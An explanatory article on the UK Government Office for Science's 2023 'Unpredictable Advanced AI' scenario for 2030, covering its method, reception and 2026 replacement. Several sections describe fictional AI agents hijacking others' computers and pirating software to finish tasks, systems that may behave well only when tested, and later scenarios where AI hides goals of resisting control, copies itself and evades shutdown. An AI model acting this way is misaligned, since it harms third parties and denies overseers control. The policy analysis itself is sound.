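# "Unpredictable Advanced AI": a UK government scenario for 2030

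## How the UK government built five AI scenarios in 2023

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" is the first of five scenarios for 2030 that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published in October 2023. In the scenario, open-source developers release highly capable autonomous AI agents in the late 2020s. Within weeks a small number of users do serious damage with them, some by accident and some on purpose, and the authorities cannot keep up. GO-Science wrote the five scenarios to help policymakers test their plans against different futures, and did not present this one as a forecast.

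### The summit and its papers

GO-Science gives scientific advice to the UK prime minister and government departments. Through its Foresight work, it studies how long-term changes might affect policy. It began research on the future of the most advanced AI in April 2023, and soon had a deadline for that work, the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government limited the summit to the most capable general-purpose models and to narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended and endorsed a declaration on managing AI risks together.

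The UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023) on 25 October, a week before the summit, as a discussion paper for the delegates. Its main text covers harms to society, misuse, and loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The scenarios appeared in an annex by GO-Science, *Future risks of frontier AI*. The words "Not a statement of government policy" appear under the annex's title. GO-Science said it was proposing no policy responses and invited readers to challenge its conclusions. The main paper has a similar disclaimer, which also covers its review panel. The panel members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on the text without endorsing it.

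The annex contained a short version of each scenario and a promise of a fuller report "shortly". That report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government did not put it online until 28 April 2025. The update log has a one-line entry for it, with no reason for the delay. GO-Science had set the "key turning points" of its stories in 2025, and about a third of that year had passed by the time the report appeared. The report has longer narratives, an account of the method, advice on using the scenarios and the results of public workshops. GO-Science replaced all the scenarios with a new set in June 2026.

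### The terms

The government defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 the term mainly covered large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, but in the scenarios it refers to the most capable models in 2030.

A scenario is a plausible story about the future that people use to test plans. "Plausible" here means only that the experts GO-Science consulted generally felt the story could happen. The five scenarios have no assigned probabilities and can overlap. GO-Science expected the real future to contain elements of all of them.

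In the 2023 texts, an open-source model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Later texts mostly say "open-weight", because the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company can instead keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an interface. The main text of the UK government's *Frontier AI* explains that this choice affects safety because a company can monitor an interface and close it, but nobody can recall a model once others have copies. Even in 2023, retraining a copy to disable its safety features was fairly cheap. The government also described open release as essential for innovation and for wider research into safety.

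An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing sub-goals and using software tools such as a web browser. Agents were crude in 2023. The best known, AutoGPT, combined the language model GPT-4 with a control program, or "scaffold", that prompted the model to break a goal into smaller tasks and do them one by one. Users reported that it often got stuck in a loop.

The scenario involves more than one kind of harm. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. A side effect is unintended harm that arises when a system pursues its set goal and disregards other damage. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. The last two can overlap. An agent that takes over other people's computers to finish a legitimate task causes a side effect, and it is also misaligned by the definition in the UK government's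 annex. In its discussion of existential risk, GO-Science still distinguished a misaligned model with dangerous goals, such as gathering power, from unintended side effects. Of the two, the scenario mentions only side effects.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems that have many interacting parts and are hard to measure. The analyst lists the parts and the values each could take, then rules out pairs of values that could not sensibly occur together. The remaining combinations are the candidate scenarios.

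Desk research and workshops first produced a list of 27 "sub-uncertainties", from the supply of chips to public sentiment. (The table in the full scenarios report lists 28.) GO-Science grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both highly important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It treated some other developments as more or less settled and included them in the background of every scenario. For example, frontier models would keep improving for the next few years, and a few companies would probably stay at or close to the frontier.

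For each critical uncertainty GO-Science then described two extreme outcomes for 2030:

| Critical uncertainty | Some of its sub-uncertainties | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Generality, autonomy, self-improvement | Gradual progress; systems answer requests under human oversight | Early artificial general intelligence, at or above human level on most cognitive tasks; it acts without human input and improves itself |
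| Ownership, access and constraints | Market structure, open or closed models, computing power | Big technology companies own most systems and control access | Start-ups and open-source developers play a larger part; models need less computing power |
| Safety | Interpretability, controllability, AI in critical systems | Safety methods keep pace with new systems | Safety methods lag; companies deploy systems before full evaluation |
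| Level and distribution of use | Public sentiment, skills, misuse | AI plays a small part in daily life and the public is wary | AI is part of many daily routines and the public is positive |
| Geopolitical context | Cooperation on AI, conflict, supply chains | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Each extreme combines several assumptions, some of which don't have to go together. For example, "open access" is paired with lower investment per model and lower computing needs. A company that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away fits neither extreme, although Meta had already done this with its Llama 2 model in July 2023.

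Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science conceded that the either-or choice was unrealistic. It used the extremes only to reduce the number of candidates, and put the detail back later. It then tested each outcome against every outcome on the other four uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the three remaining uncertainties can each still go either way. Thirteen combinations survived, and experts voted on them to help GO-Science choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

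The experts thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, because big companies with plenty of data and computing power were the most likely source of a leap in ability and would control who used the result. They thought open access fitted best with low capability, since open-source developers catch up when the leaders slow down. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" goes against both judgements by combining high capability with open access. The scenario could be kept because the test eliminated only combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, and a narrative can include a reason for an unusual one. Here the reason is a chip shortage, which pushes open-source developers towards systems that need less computing power.

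The rest of the combination is easier to defend. The scenario also has low safety, low use and low global cooperation. Its five features form ten pairs, and at least six of these are among the pairs that the experts considered most coherent. They reasoned, for instance, that open systems are harder for authorities to monitor and that people are unlikely to trust systems with safety problems. The scenario is therefore coherent if a reader accepts its starting point. But according to the UK government's annex, the balance of opinion among the experts was that open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories.

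In the last stage, GO-Science wrote the narratives and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties. It also rated how widely various groups would use frontier AI in 2030, from "low" to "high". It based these ratings on the narratives, not on any quantitative study.

### No new policy and no happy endings

Every scenario assumes that the UK government introduces no new measures on AI before 2030. GO-Science called this writing "policy off", and did it so that officials could test a proposed regulation against a future that does not already contain it. But GO-Science described a UK government that does nothing until 2030 as implausible.

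It also left out any future that turns out largely well. Most of the experts believed that good outcomes would require policy intervention, so a scenario without new policy was unlikely to end well. The full scenarios report describes a positive future separately from the five, with higher productivity, better public services and medical advances. The five scenarios also include benefits, but always alongside problems that policymakers would have to solve.

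The five scenarios cannot show how likely harm is, because GO-Science chose only troubled futures. The UK government's annex to the same work includes a scale from intelligence assessment on which "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent. GO-Science used that phrase for its expectation that a select few companies would develop frontier models in the near future, but it attached no such phrase to any scenario.

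The scenarios also can't show what a policy would achieve, since none of them contains one. GO-Science left that to users and supplied a grid for "stress-testing", in which a team takes one proposal through all five scenarios and asks what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and whether people in 2030 would consider it a success. In an example from the annex, rules on transparency and oversight would do much less in a world of low cooperation, where they apply in only a few countries. The authorities in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" fall behind partly because GO-Science had ruled out new UK measures before writing the story.

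GO-Science suggested two other exercises. In "backcasting", a team describes the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, the team tests a plan against sudden shocks, using ten "wildcards" GO-Science provided, which it thought possible but unlikely by 2030. One is a security breach at the leading AI company that makes its models available to anyone with the skill and resources to run them. Such a breach would spread powerful AI widely, as in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but without a breakthrough by open-source developers. Another is a system that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at all cognitive tasks.

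### Expert advice and haste

More than 50 experts contributed to the October 2023 paper, and more than 30 people from industry and academia worked on its scenarios. Including officials, more than 70 people contributed across the two documents. Government departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, also gave advice. The outside contributors included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. GO-Science was alert to the interests of some of these contributors, and warned in the UK government's annex that many people who claimed artificial general intelligence was imminent had a commercial stake in it, and that independent experts generally could not inspect the systems.

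The main weakness was that the work was rushed, as GO-Science admitted. It in effect thanked contributors to the October paper for working to "often unreasonable" deadlines, and noted that many of the paper's references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. In the full scenarios report, GO-Science wrote that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly to be ready for the summit, and that it might have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. It expected parts of the scenarios to become outdated quickly and cautioned that they might not suit every question about AI policy.

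Judging by the acknowledgements, developers of open models may have had little input. Of the 29 outside experts named in the full scenarios report, six worked at Google DeepMind and none at Meta, which GO-Science had singled out as a developer of open models with the resources to compete at the frontier. The longer list in the October paper includes the head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for releasing its image models openly, but nobody from Meta.

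## What the scenario says and how it differs from the other four

### From a chip shortage to autonomous agents

In GO-Science's full version of the scenario, a global conflict in 2025 disrupts supplies from a key manufacturer of advanced chips. Only the big AI laboratories can afford the few chips that remain. They keep trying to improve their models with more computing power and data, but shortages of chips and new data sources slow them down. Open-source developers turn to systems of interacting tools that need less computing power and training data, and they begin to produce useful components. Several well-known developers leave the big laboratories to join them because they worry that a few large companies are gaining too much power.

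For most people the middle of the decade is fairly calm. Mainstream AI tools improve steadily under human oversight and help workers more often than they replace them. Productivity rises a little and economic growth starts to recover. Disinformation campaigns and other serious misuse occur, but the big companies track these problems and adjust their models.

In the late 2020s, a group of open-source developers makes a breakthrough by combining several capable but narrow AI systems into highly autonomous agents. A user sets a task, and the agents quickly work out a strategy with sub-goals. They learn new skills or software as needed, and they search and manipulate the internet until they reach the goal. They can also interact flexibly with one another. The big laboratories had not fully foreseen this design and need a few weeks to catch up.

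Hostile groups can do serious damage in a few weeks because they have followed the open-source work closely and can use the agents as soon as they are released. They still have their copies when the laboratories catch up.

The story begins and ends with conflict. The agents give countries new cyber and military capabilities, which lead to a series of incidents and emerging conflicts between blocs. Governments then find it harder to cooperate on the damage AI is doing.

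### Side effects and misuse

Some of the harm is unintended. The agents put their main objective ahead of avoiding damage, so some of them pirate software or take over other people's data and computing power to finish a task. Most users try to prevent this, but some have accidents. GO-Science wrote that accidental harm quickly becomes more frequent and more severe, though it gave no example more serious than these thefts.

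The worst events in the story all result from people misusing the agents. Some use them for cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services. By 2030, intelligence services know of terrorist groups that are using the agents to develop bioweapons. It seems only a matter of time before one of the plots succeeds, but no biological attack has taken place when the story ends.

The difference matters for policy because better-designed agents and more careful users would reduce the side effects but would not stop a terrorist group, which could remove any safeguards from its own copy.

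The short version in the UK government's October 2023 annex is milder in several places. There the terrorist groups are only "trying" to develop bioweapons, with no suggestion that one is bound to succeed. Side effects "can arise", whereas in the full scenarios report they do arise. The annex mentions new cyber capabilities but not military ones, and it leaves out software piracy. The full report adds a worry that the attacks will permanently damage the reputation of open-source developers, who maintain many critical parts of ordinary software and security systems. Some of these differences only reflect the full report's greater length, but the bioweapons change is more substantial because the authorities are just starting to notice the threat in the annex and expect it to come true in the full report. The full report is, however, more hopeful about science and has more to say about the benefits.

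### A small number of users

Academics who adopt the agents make a series of rapid discoveries, including vaccines for several infectious diseases and new materials for storing energy. Many developers find new uses for the open-source systems and fix their bugs. Because the agents need less computing power, they could reduce AI's environmental footprint. New companies can enter a market that a few large firms had dominated, which GO-Science saw as a possible opportunity for the UK economy. But society would get the full benefit only after developers had turned the agents into reliable products and tested them thoroughly.

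Few people use the agents directly. GO-Science rated adoption "high" among higher-skilled people and start-ups, "medium" in large companies, and "low" among lower-skilled people, in other small and medium-sized businesses and in the public sector. Larger businesses mostly stay with the less capable mainstream tools. Start-ups that have skilled staff and are willing to take risks move ahead of established firms, and economic inequality grows.

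The low level of use does little to limit the harm, because a single group can attack a hospital with agents that the hospital would consider too risky to install. Public services therefore face many of the dangers of the new agents but get few of the benefits. This also explains why the public is nervous about the technology even though it is producing vaccines. By 2030 people disagree about whether anyone can harness it for the good of society.

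### Responsibility after release

GO-Science asked whether regulating the original developers of a highly capable system would be enough if anyone could adapt it after its release, and suggested that laws might need to cover every potential developer and user. According to the UK government's annex, open-source developers are difficult to hold to account, particularly across borders. GO-Science also warned that restrictions could slow the research that produces the scenario's benefits.

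Controlling open models is harder still. GO-Science advised policymakers to consider systems that could track, control or shut down these models after release. It did not explain how a shutdown would work, and it accepted elsewhere in the report that the developer cannot control how people use a model once the weights are freely available. Delegates at Bletchley Park acknowledged that nobody can withdraw such a model, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). A government might still be able to act on the cloud services that run the agents, or on the people who misuse them.

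What happens before release therefore matters most in this scenario, but it is described in the least detail. The developers have built little safety infrastructure, and GO-Science did not describe anyone testing the agents or deciding whether to publish them. A policymaker who wanted to prevent this future, and not just respond to it, would have to fill in those steps.

### The other four scenarios

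In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres and concern about running out of good training data lead the big technology companies to focus on specialised systems. By 2030 these systems can do many jobs in accounting, IT, taxi driving and freight, partly through robots and self-driving vehicles. They generally behave as their operators expect. The harm comes from successful automation, which increases unemployment and poverty and leads to protests and strikes.

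The "AI 'Wild West'" scenario has a crowded market of moderately capable systems from big companies, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, other states steal trade secrets, and people find it almost impossible to tell AI-generated content from human work. No single system is especially dangerous, but the police and other authorities cannot cope with the number and variety of offences.

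In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a big technology company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks with little or no oversight. Businesses and the public adopt it widely, the economy grows, and some employers shorten the working week. The system has passed the agreed safety checks, but experts increasingly doubt that anyone can test something this capable in all its possible uses.

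In "AI Disappoints", AI systems still make too many mistakes and struggle with tasks with several steps. Investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing after an "AI bust" in 2025. The slow pace gives safety researchers time to make progress, and countries become more willing to work together, partly because the effects of climate change worsen.

GO-Science gave the scenarios these scores, where 5 means the most capable, the most open, the safest, the most widely used and the most cooperative:

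| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Total difference from "Unpredictable Advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

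The last column adds up the gaps between the scores. It is a rough calculation, not a GO-Science figure, and it gives all five uncertainties equal weight, though they may not be equally important.

"Unpredictable Advanced AI" is at one end of the scale on four of the five uncertainties, more than any other scenario. The most similar scenario is "Wild West". Only these two have open access, and in both, people misuse systems that are hard to monitor while the authorities fall behind. The main difference is capability. In "Wild West" the authorities face a large volume of fraud and other crime that builds up over years, whereas in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" a few users do great damage within weeks. More police officers or automated fraud detection might help a good deal against the crime in "Wild West" but very little against a bioweapon.

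"Knife Edge" has the same capability score as "Unpredictable Advanced AI" but the opposite score for access. In "Knife Edge", one company controls the system, and GO-Science gave the scenario a 4 for safety and a 5 for use. But it also wrote that "Knife Edge" has the most potential of the five to end in catastrophe. The safety score mainly reflects how well safety methods are keeping up, not how much is at stake. A system can therefore score well until those methods fail.

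### Could open-source developers get there first?

The experts' main objection to the combination of high capability and open access was that open-source developers lacked the resources to keep up. According to the UK government's annex, academic and open-source groups generally could not pay for their own large computing facilities, and an average academic group lacked the computing power even to run or adapt an open model. The cost of training the leading models was likely to rise further.

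The experts also said this could change if a new training method or a more efficient design delivered similar performance with much less computing power, or if combining existing models produced new capabilities. GO-Science based the breakthrough in the story on these two possibilities. The other plot devices support it, as the chip shortage gives open-source developers a reason to look for efficient methods, and the people who leave the big laboratories bring expertise with them.

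The order of events also fits the experts' view that open-source developers catch up when the leaders slow down. In the scenario, shortages of chips and data first cause a slowdown, and capability jumps only afterwards.

The chip shortage is the weakest of the devices. It hurts open-source developers more than the big laboratories, because only the laboratories can afford the remaining chips. A shortage can make developers look for a more efficient method, but it doesn't help them find one. The laboratories would have good reasons to look for the same method, and could run it on far more chips once they had it. In its general discussion of the evidence, GO-Science accepted that leading companies would quickly catch up with any notable advance by the open-source community.

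The plot devices are enough to explain a short open-source lead, which is all the early attacks require. They are a less convincing explanation for open-source systems still being at the frontier in 2030, as some of GO-Science's policy questions assume, because the big laboratories would probably have improved on the new design by then. Agents that had already been released would still be dangerous after companies built better ones. They might be easier to defend against if defenders had access to the better systems, but GO-Science did not explore this.

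The scores also make the scenario look more extreme than the story does. It gets the top capability score, which stands for early artificial general intelligence that can act in the physical world, set its own goals and improve itself. In the story, however, users set the tasks and the agents choose only sub-goals. GO-Science rated their use for physical work "low" and did not describe them improving themselves beyond learning new skills. A capability score of 4 might have fitted them better.

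The access score of 5 also only partly fits the scenario. GO-Science's definition of the open extreme includes an unconstrained supply of data, chips and algorithms, but this story depends on a shortage of chips and data. The score fits who can obtain the agents, but not the supplies that developers need to build them. This doesn't make the story incoherent, but it shows how much GO-Science had combined in a single scale. In GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the scenario that focuses on open models, "Open Frontier", has slowing progress, which is closer to what the experts had said in 2023.

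### How much control do people lose?

According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the Bletchley summit concentrated on two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" is mostly about misuse. Its autonomous agents do things their users never intended, but they do not escape human control.

The UK government's annex lists several likely future risks, including that people lose control and oversight of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions. It separates this from a malicious person gaining new capabilities and from a well-meaning person applying a system badly. Most of the harm in the scenario falls into these last two categories. An agent that takes over a stranger's computer is a partial exception because it has gone beyond what its user wanted, but GO-Science doesn't say that the user is unable to stop it.

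The annex sets a much higher bar for existential risk, which it defines as a risk of human extinction or the collapse of society. A model would have to gain or be given some control over systems with significant effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and then be able to manipulate them while making countermeasures ineffective. The summit's main discussion paper sets a similar condition for a catastrophic loss of control, a risk it describes as hypothetical and "hotly disputed" (reproduced in the LessWrong post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*). In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents help people attack infrastructure, but no agent gains lasting control of it.

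GO-Science's experts named several capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely. The agents in the scenario clearly have autonomy, and they interact with one another, which is at least close to cooperation between AI systems. They do not show the other capabilities on the list, which are evading shutdown, copying themselves, behaving differently when tested, and rewriting themselves. They do take over other people's computers, which might be a step towards evading shutdown because an agent could keep running there, but they do this only to finish their tasks.

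The annex also describes three broad routes to catastrophe. The first is a misaligned system that improves itself and avoids correction, which goes well beyond the side effects in this scenario. The second is a single company whose model comes to control many key systems, and the third is a society that depends on AI it does not understand. The last two do not fit a world where access is open and the public sector hardly uses the new agents. The scenario's closest link to existential risk is indirect. According to the annex, AI could contribute to a catastrophe if its actions set off a conflict, and this scenario ends with conflicts emerging between blocs of countries and terrorists working on bioweapons. GO-Science did not say how far either might go.

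"Knife Edge" is much closer to a loss of control. The evaluators can't tell whether the system is safe or only behaving well because it recognises the test. They also worry that it could get around its safeguards, carry out its own training runs or improve its own code. Some researchers in the story fear this would lead to a superintelligence that nobody could control. None of this has happened by 2030. The company still holds the only copy of the system and could in principle switch it off, if society has not become too dependent on it.

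In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", by contrast, each user may be able to stop an agent on their own computer, but no company or government can stop all the agents.

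## How the scenario was received, and why it was dropped in 2026

### Thirty-two members of the public

The most direct evidence of how people react to "Unpredictable Advanced AI" comes from workshops that GO-Science commissioned for the full scenarios report. Thinks, a research consultancy, recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each person attended two sessions. In the first, held face to face, they discussed how much safety, capability, use and constraints mattered to the UK's future with AI, went through summaries of the five scenarios, and then discussed the same four factors again. In the second, held online, they revisited the risks and opportunities and discussed who should act on them.

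The participants found this scenario largely plausible. Some felt it was "already starting to happen", and they thought living in it would be frightening and chaotic. They saw promise in faster data analysis, especially for medicine, but their fear of accidents and misuse outweighed it. One participant thought terrorists using the technology might kill more people than medicine would save, and said "the fact everyone can use it is too much."

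They also wanted strong constraints on AI. For the workshops, GO-Science had widened the "constraints" factor to include laws and regulation so that people could discuss them. A participant who asked for high constraints might therefore have meant stricter laws, less access to powerful computers, or both. The result doesn't show that the group would have supported a ban on open release.

A few participants worried that people would lose touch with one another and come to depend on the technology, although hardly anyone in the scenario uses the new agents directly. They seem to have been reacting partly to AI in general. The comment that the scenario was "already starting to happen" may also have been partly about AI in general, since in 2023 agents were still crude but misuse of AI was already familiar.

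Of the other scenarios, the participants thought "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and the backlash it described were inevitable, though a few saw its problems as early difficulties that would pass. They found "Wild West" somewhat plausible if the government regulated AI badly. They were divided on "Knife Edge", which left some scared of the unknown. They preferred "AI Disappoints", in which, as one put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here", but they disagreed about whether it would happen.

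The public found this scenario easier to believe than the experts did. The two groups were probably judging different things. The experts had considered whether open-source developers could afford to reach the frontier, while the members of the public who took part commented mostly on whether people would abuse a powerful tool that anyone could get.

The workshops are weak evidence of wider public opinion. GO-Science said it had run them faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and that the participants were not "informed citizens" of the kind a full deliberative exercise produces. It reported themes rather than votes, so it gave no figure for how many participants held the "largely plausible" view. The material also emphasised risk, which the facilitators repeatedly pointed out to the group. That emphasis probably explains some of the participants' pessimism, but they had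 expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario.

### Headlines about extinction

In October 2023, the London business newspaper City AM led its story *No10* with the government's admission that it could not rule out an "existential threat" from AI. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), on an Irish news site, took the same line. Both also reported that experts thought such a threat very unlikely. The admission comes from a different part of the annex that contains the scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). But "Unpredictable Advanced AI" includes no direct threat to human survival, so these headlines don't show how anyone received it.

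Scientists also commented mostly on other things. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists, contains responses from more than 20 experts to the government's papers and a speech by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. None named this scenario, and only Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who had consulted for GO-Science's report, mentioned the scenarios at all. Liakata thought the papers summarised the research well, and considered job disruption far more likely than extinction by a superintelligent system.

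Several critics in the collection thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative dangers. Mike Cook of King's College London said that Sunak's talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction distracted people from harm that AI was already causing. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge complained that the summit left out what most people worry about, such as digital skills and how to work with AI.

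These criticisms apply more to the speech and the summit than to the annex, where the Government Office for Science had conceded much of the point. It wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be "inefficient", and that work on today's harms would be good preparation for some later ones. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved that the papers were more concerned with near-term risks than early signs had suggested. The scenario contains both sorts of risk. Its cyber-attacks are a worse version of a problem that already existed in 2023, while its terrorist bioweapons are closer to what Cook objected to.

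The workshops partly support Neff. The participants worried a great deal about jobs and wanted schools to prepare children for AI. But crime was also among their greatest concerns, and they put safety ahead of everything else, so officials were not alone in worrying about misuse.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath made a more technical objection, disputing some researchers' fear that language models would suddenly acquire abilities nobody had planned. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues attributed apparent leaps in ability to the models' memory, skill with language and ability to pick up a task from a few examples. They found no sign of reasoning beyond that. Tayyar Madabushi concluded that users could control the models and developers could deploy them without fear of hidden dangerous abilities.

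Even if this was right in 2023, it would not have made the scenario much safer. A terrorist who directs an agent towards a weapon is in control of the agent, and Tayyar Madabushi agreed that misuse needed attention. The argument is also much weaker now, because by June 2026 GO-Science was describing models that reason through complex problems before they act and outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions.

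Two other complaints in the Science Media Centre collection were about omissions. Mittelstadt called the neglect of AI's environmental impact a "huge oversight". The annex contains only a few remarks on the subject, though the full scenarios report later included an environmental outlook for each scenario. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected that the term "frontier AI" excludes systems built for one task, which are far more common and pose many of the same risks. His criticism is fair for the papers as a whole but applies less to this scenario, because its dangerous agents are made from several narrow systems.

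### The argument over open models

Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham came closest to describing the scenario, without naming it. The government had used Wheeler's work on AI-enabled biological attacks, and Wheeler did not think the government had exaggerated the risks. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Wheeler argued that nobody should wait for evidence of harm, especially from open-source systems, because there is no way to put guardrails on them or track their use. Wheeler considered models built for specific tasks in biology more dangerous than frontier models, but expected this to change. Wheeler also noted that people were increasingly combining AI with web search, software and robotics, a combination much like the breakthrough in the scenario.

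Other contributors were more worried about a few companies having too much power. Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford said that only a few opaque technology firms really governed AI, and Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh complained that a handful of billionaires controlled most of it. In the scenario, this worry leads developers to leave the big laboratories and join the open-source effort.

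In the annex, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gave arguments for and against open models. They can be misused and are difficult to regulate, but many more developers can check them for bias and faults, and people can adapt them to particular needs. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a single safety failure or hidden bias can spread to all the products built on them. The companies that own those models may also gain too much influence over their own regulation. In the full report, GO-Science left policymakers to decide whether the benefits of openness were worth the risks.

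The scenario is less balanced than this. Outside developers fix bugs in the agents only after release, because GO-Science described no earlier testing. A defender of open models could reasonably reply that developers can invite scrutiny earlier, for example by releasing a system in stages. "Knife Edge" covers the opposite danger, a single company with enormous power. The full set of scenarios therefore covers both sides of the dispute, but an official who read only "Unpredictable Advanced AI" would get a stronger case against openness than the evidence in the annex supports.

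### Use in government

The full scenarios report drew some notice from lawyers when it appeared in April 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon's guide to the report, *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030*, named the scenario and repeated GO-Science's summary.

In the 2026 revision, GO-Science wrote that departments across government had used its five scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios were in regular demand. This is GO-Science's account of its own work, and it doesn't show how often anyone tested a policy against "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

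GO-Science wants the new scenarios to have a larger role. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that they should be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. If departments all plan from the same scenarios, they are more likely to overlook a danger that GO-Science leaves out.

### The new set

GO-Science produced the revision with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gave three reasons: AI had become much more capable, companies and the public had invested in it and adopted it far more widely, and international politics had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and China had since taken the lead in open-weight systems.

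The method is the same as in 2023, but there are now six critical uncertainties. After comments from reviewers, GO-Science separated job losses from the general use of AI. It also moved shortages of chips and data out of the access uncertainty and into the capability uncertainty. This second change removes the mismatch between the old scenario's top access score and its chip shortage.

Four of the scores matter most for what happened to the old scenario:

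| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Model access | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The access score for Slow Burn is 3 in the narrative but 2 in the annex that compares the old and new sets.)

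A score of 5 for model access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open and closed systems are about equally capable, and everyone can afford the best systems. A score of 5 for capability means that AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had the top score on both equivalent scales in 2023, but no scenario in the new set scores 5 on both.

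### Merged into Take-Off

GO-Science says it merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Knife Edge" because the two overlapped, and renamed the result "Take-Off". Both had covered misalignment, and the new scenario defines that risk more clearly. GO-Science also lowered the safety score of "Knife Edge" from 4 to 1, partly to bring in themes from "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

In Take-Off, AI begins to automate its own research and improves very quickly. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Their developers have not noticed that, during training, the systems picked up goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. The systems hide these goals well enough that each incident looks like an isolated fault and each fix seems to work. Meanwhile, a race with China leads the United States to treat safety as secondary and give the systems control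 of critical infrastructure.

This takes the fears in "Knife Edge" much further, but it has little in common with "Unpredictable Advanced AI", whose agents have no concealed aims. Take-Off also reverses the old scenario's main premise. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to limit misuse. GO-Science still mentions the risk of terrorists obtaining the technology, but only as a minor part of the story.

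The overlap between the two 2023 scenarios is a weak reason for merging them. Both had a top capability score, poor international cooperation and systems that might act in unintended ways, but they had opposite scores for access. On all five scores together, "Wild West" and even "AI Disrupts the Workforce" were closer to "Unpredictable Advanced AI" than the scenario it was merged with was.

### What survived in Open Frontier

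Open Frontier contains more of the old story, although GO-Science named only "Wild West" as its closest predecessor. In it, a conflict again disrupts the supply of chips, which slows progress after 2028 and pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight systems that need less computing power. Anyone can retrain these systems to remove their safeguards, and authorities find them hard to monitor. States and criminal groups use AI to run cyber campaigns lasting weeks. GO-Science also warned that malicious people could exploit the models' scientific abilities to cause serious harm, a vaguer threat than the bioweapon plots in the 2023 scenario.

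Loss of control is more serious in Open Frontier than in the scenario it partly replaces. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, and some of these rogue systems have coordinated large numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. The agents in the 2023 scenario only hijacked data and computing power.

GO-Science also gave more credit to openness this time, writing that open systems allow closer scrutiny and more thorough evaluation, and that developers have made progress in getting them to act as intended. Open Frontier includes the main safety argument for open models, which "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had largely reduced to fixing bugs after release.

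Open Frontier's capability score of 1 understates how capable its AI is. GO-Science based its new scale on what was plausible from 2026 onwards, so even the lowest score means systems substantially more capable than those available that year. In Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, while groups of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. These abilities are close to those of the open-source agents in the 2023 scenario, which scored 5 on the old scale, though the new systems still struggle with open-ended tasks and need occasional human help.

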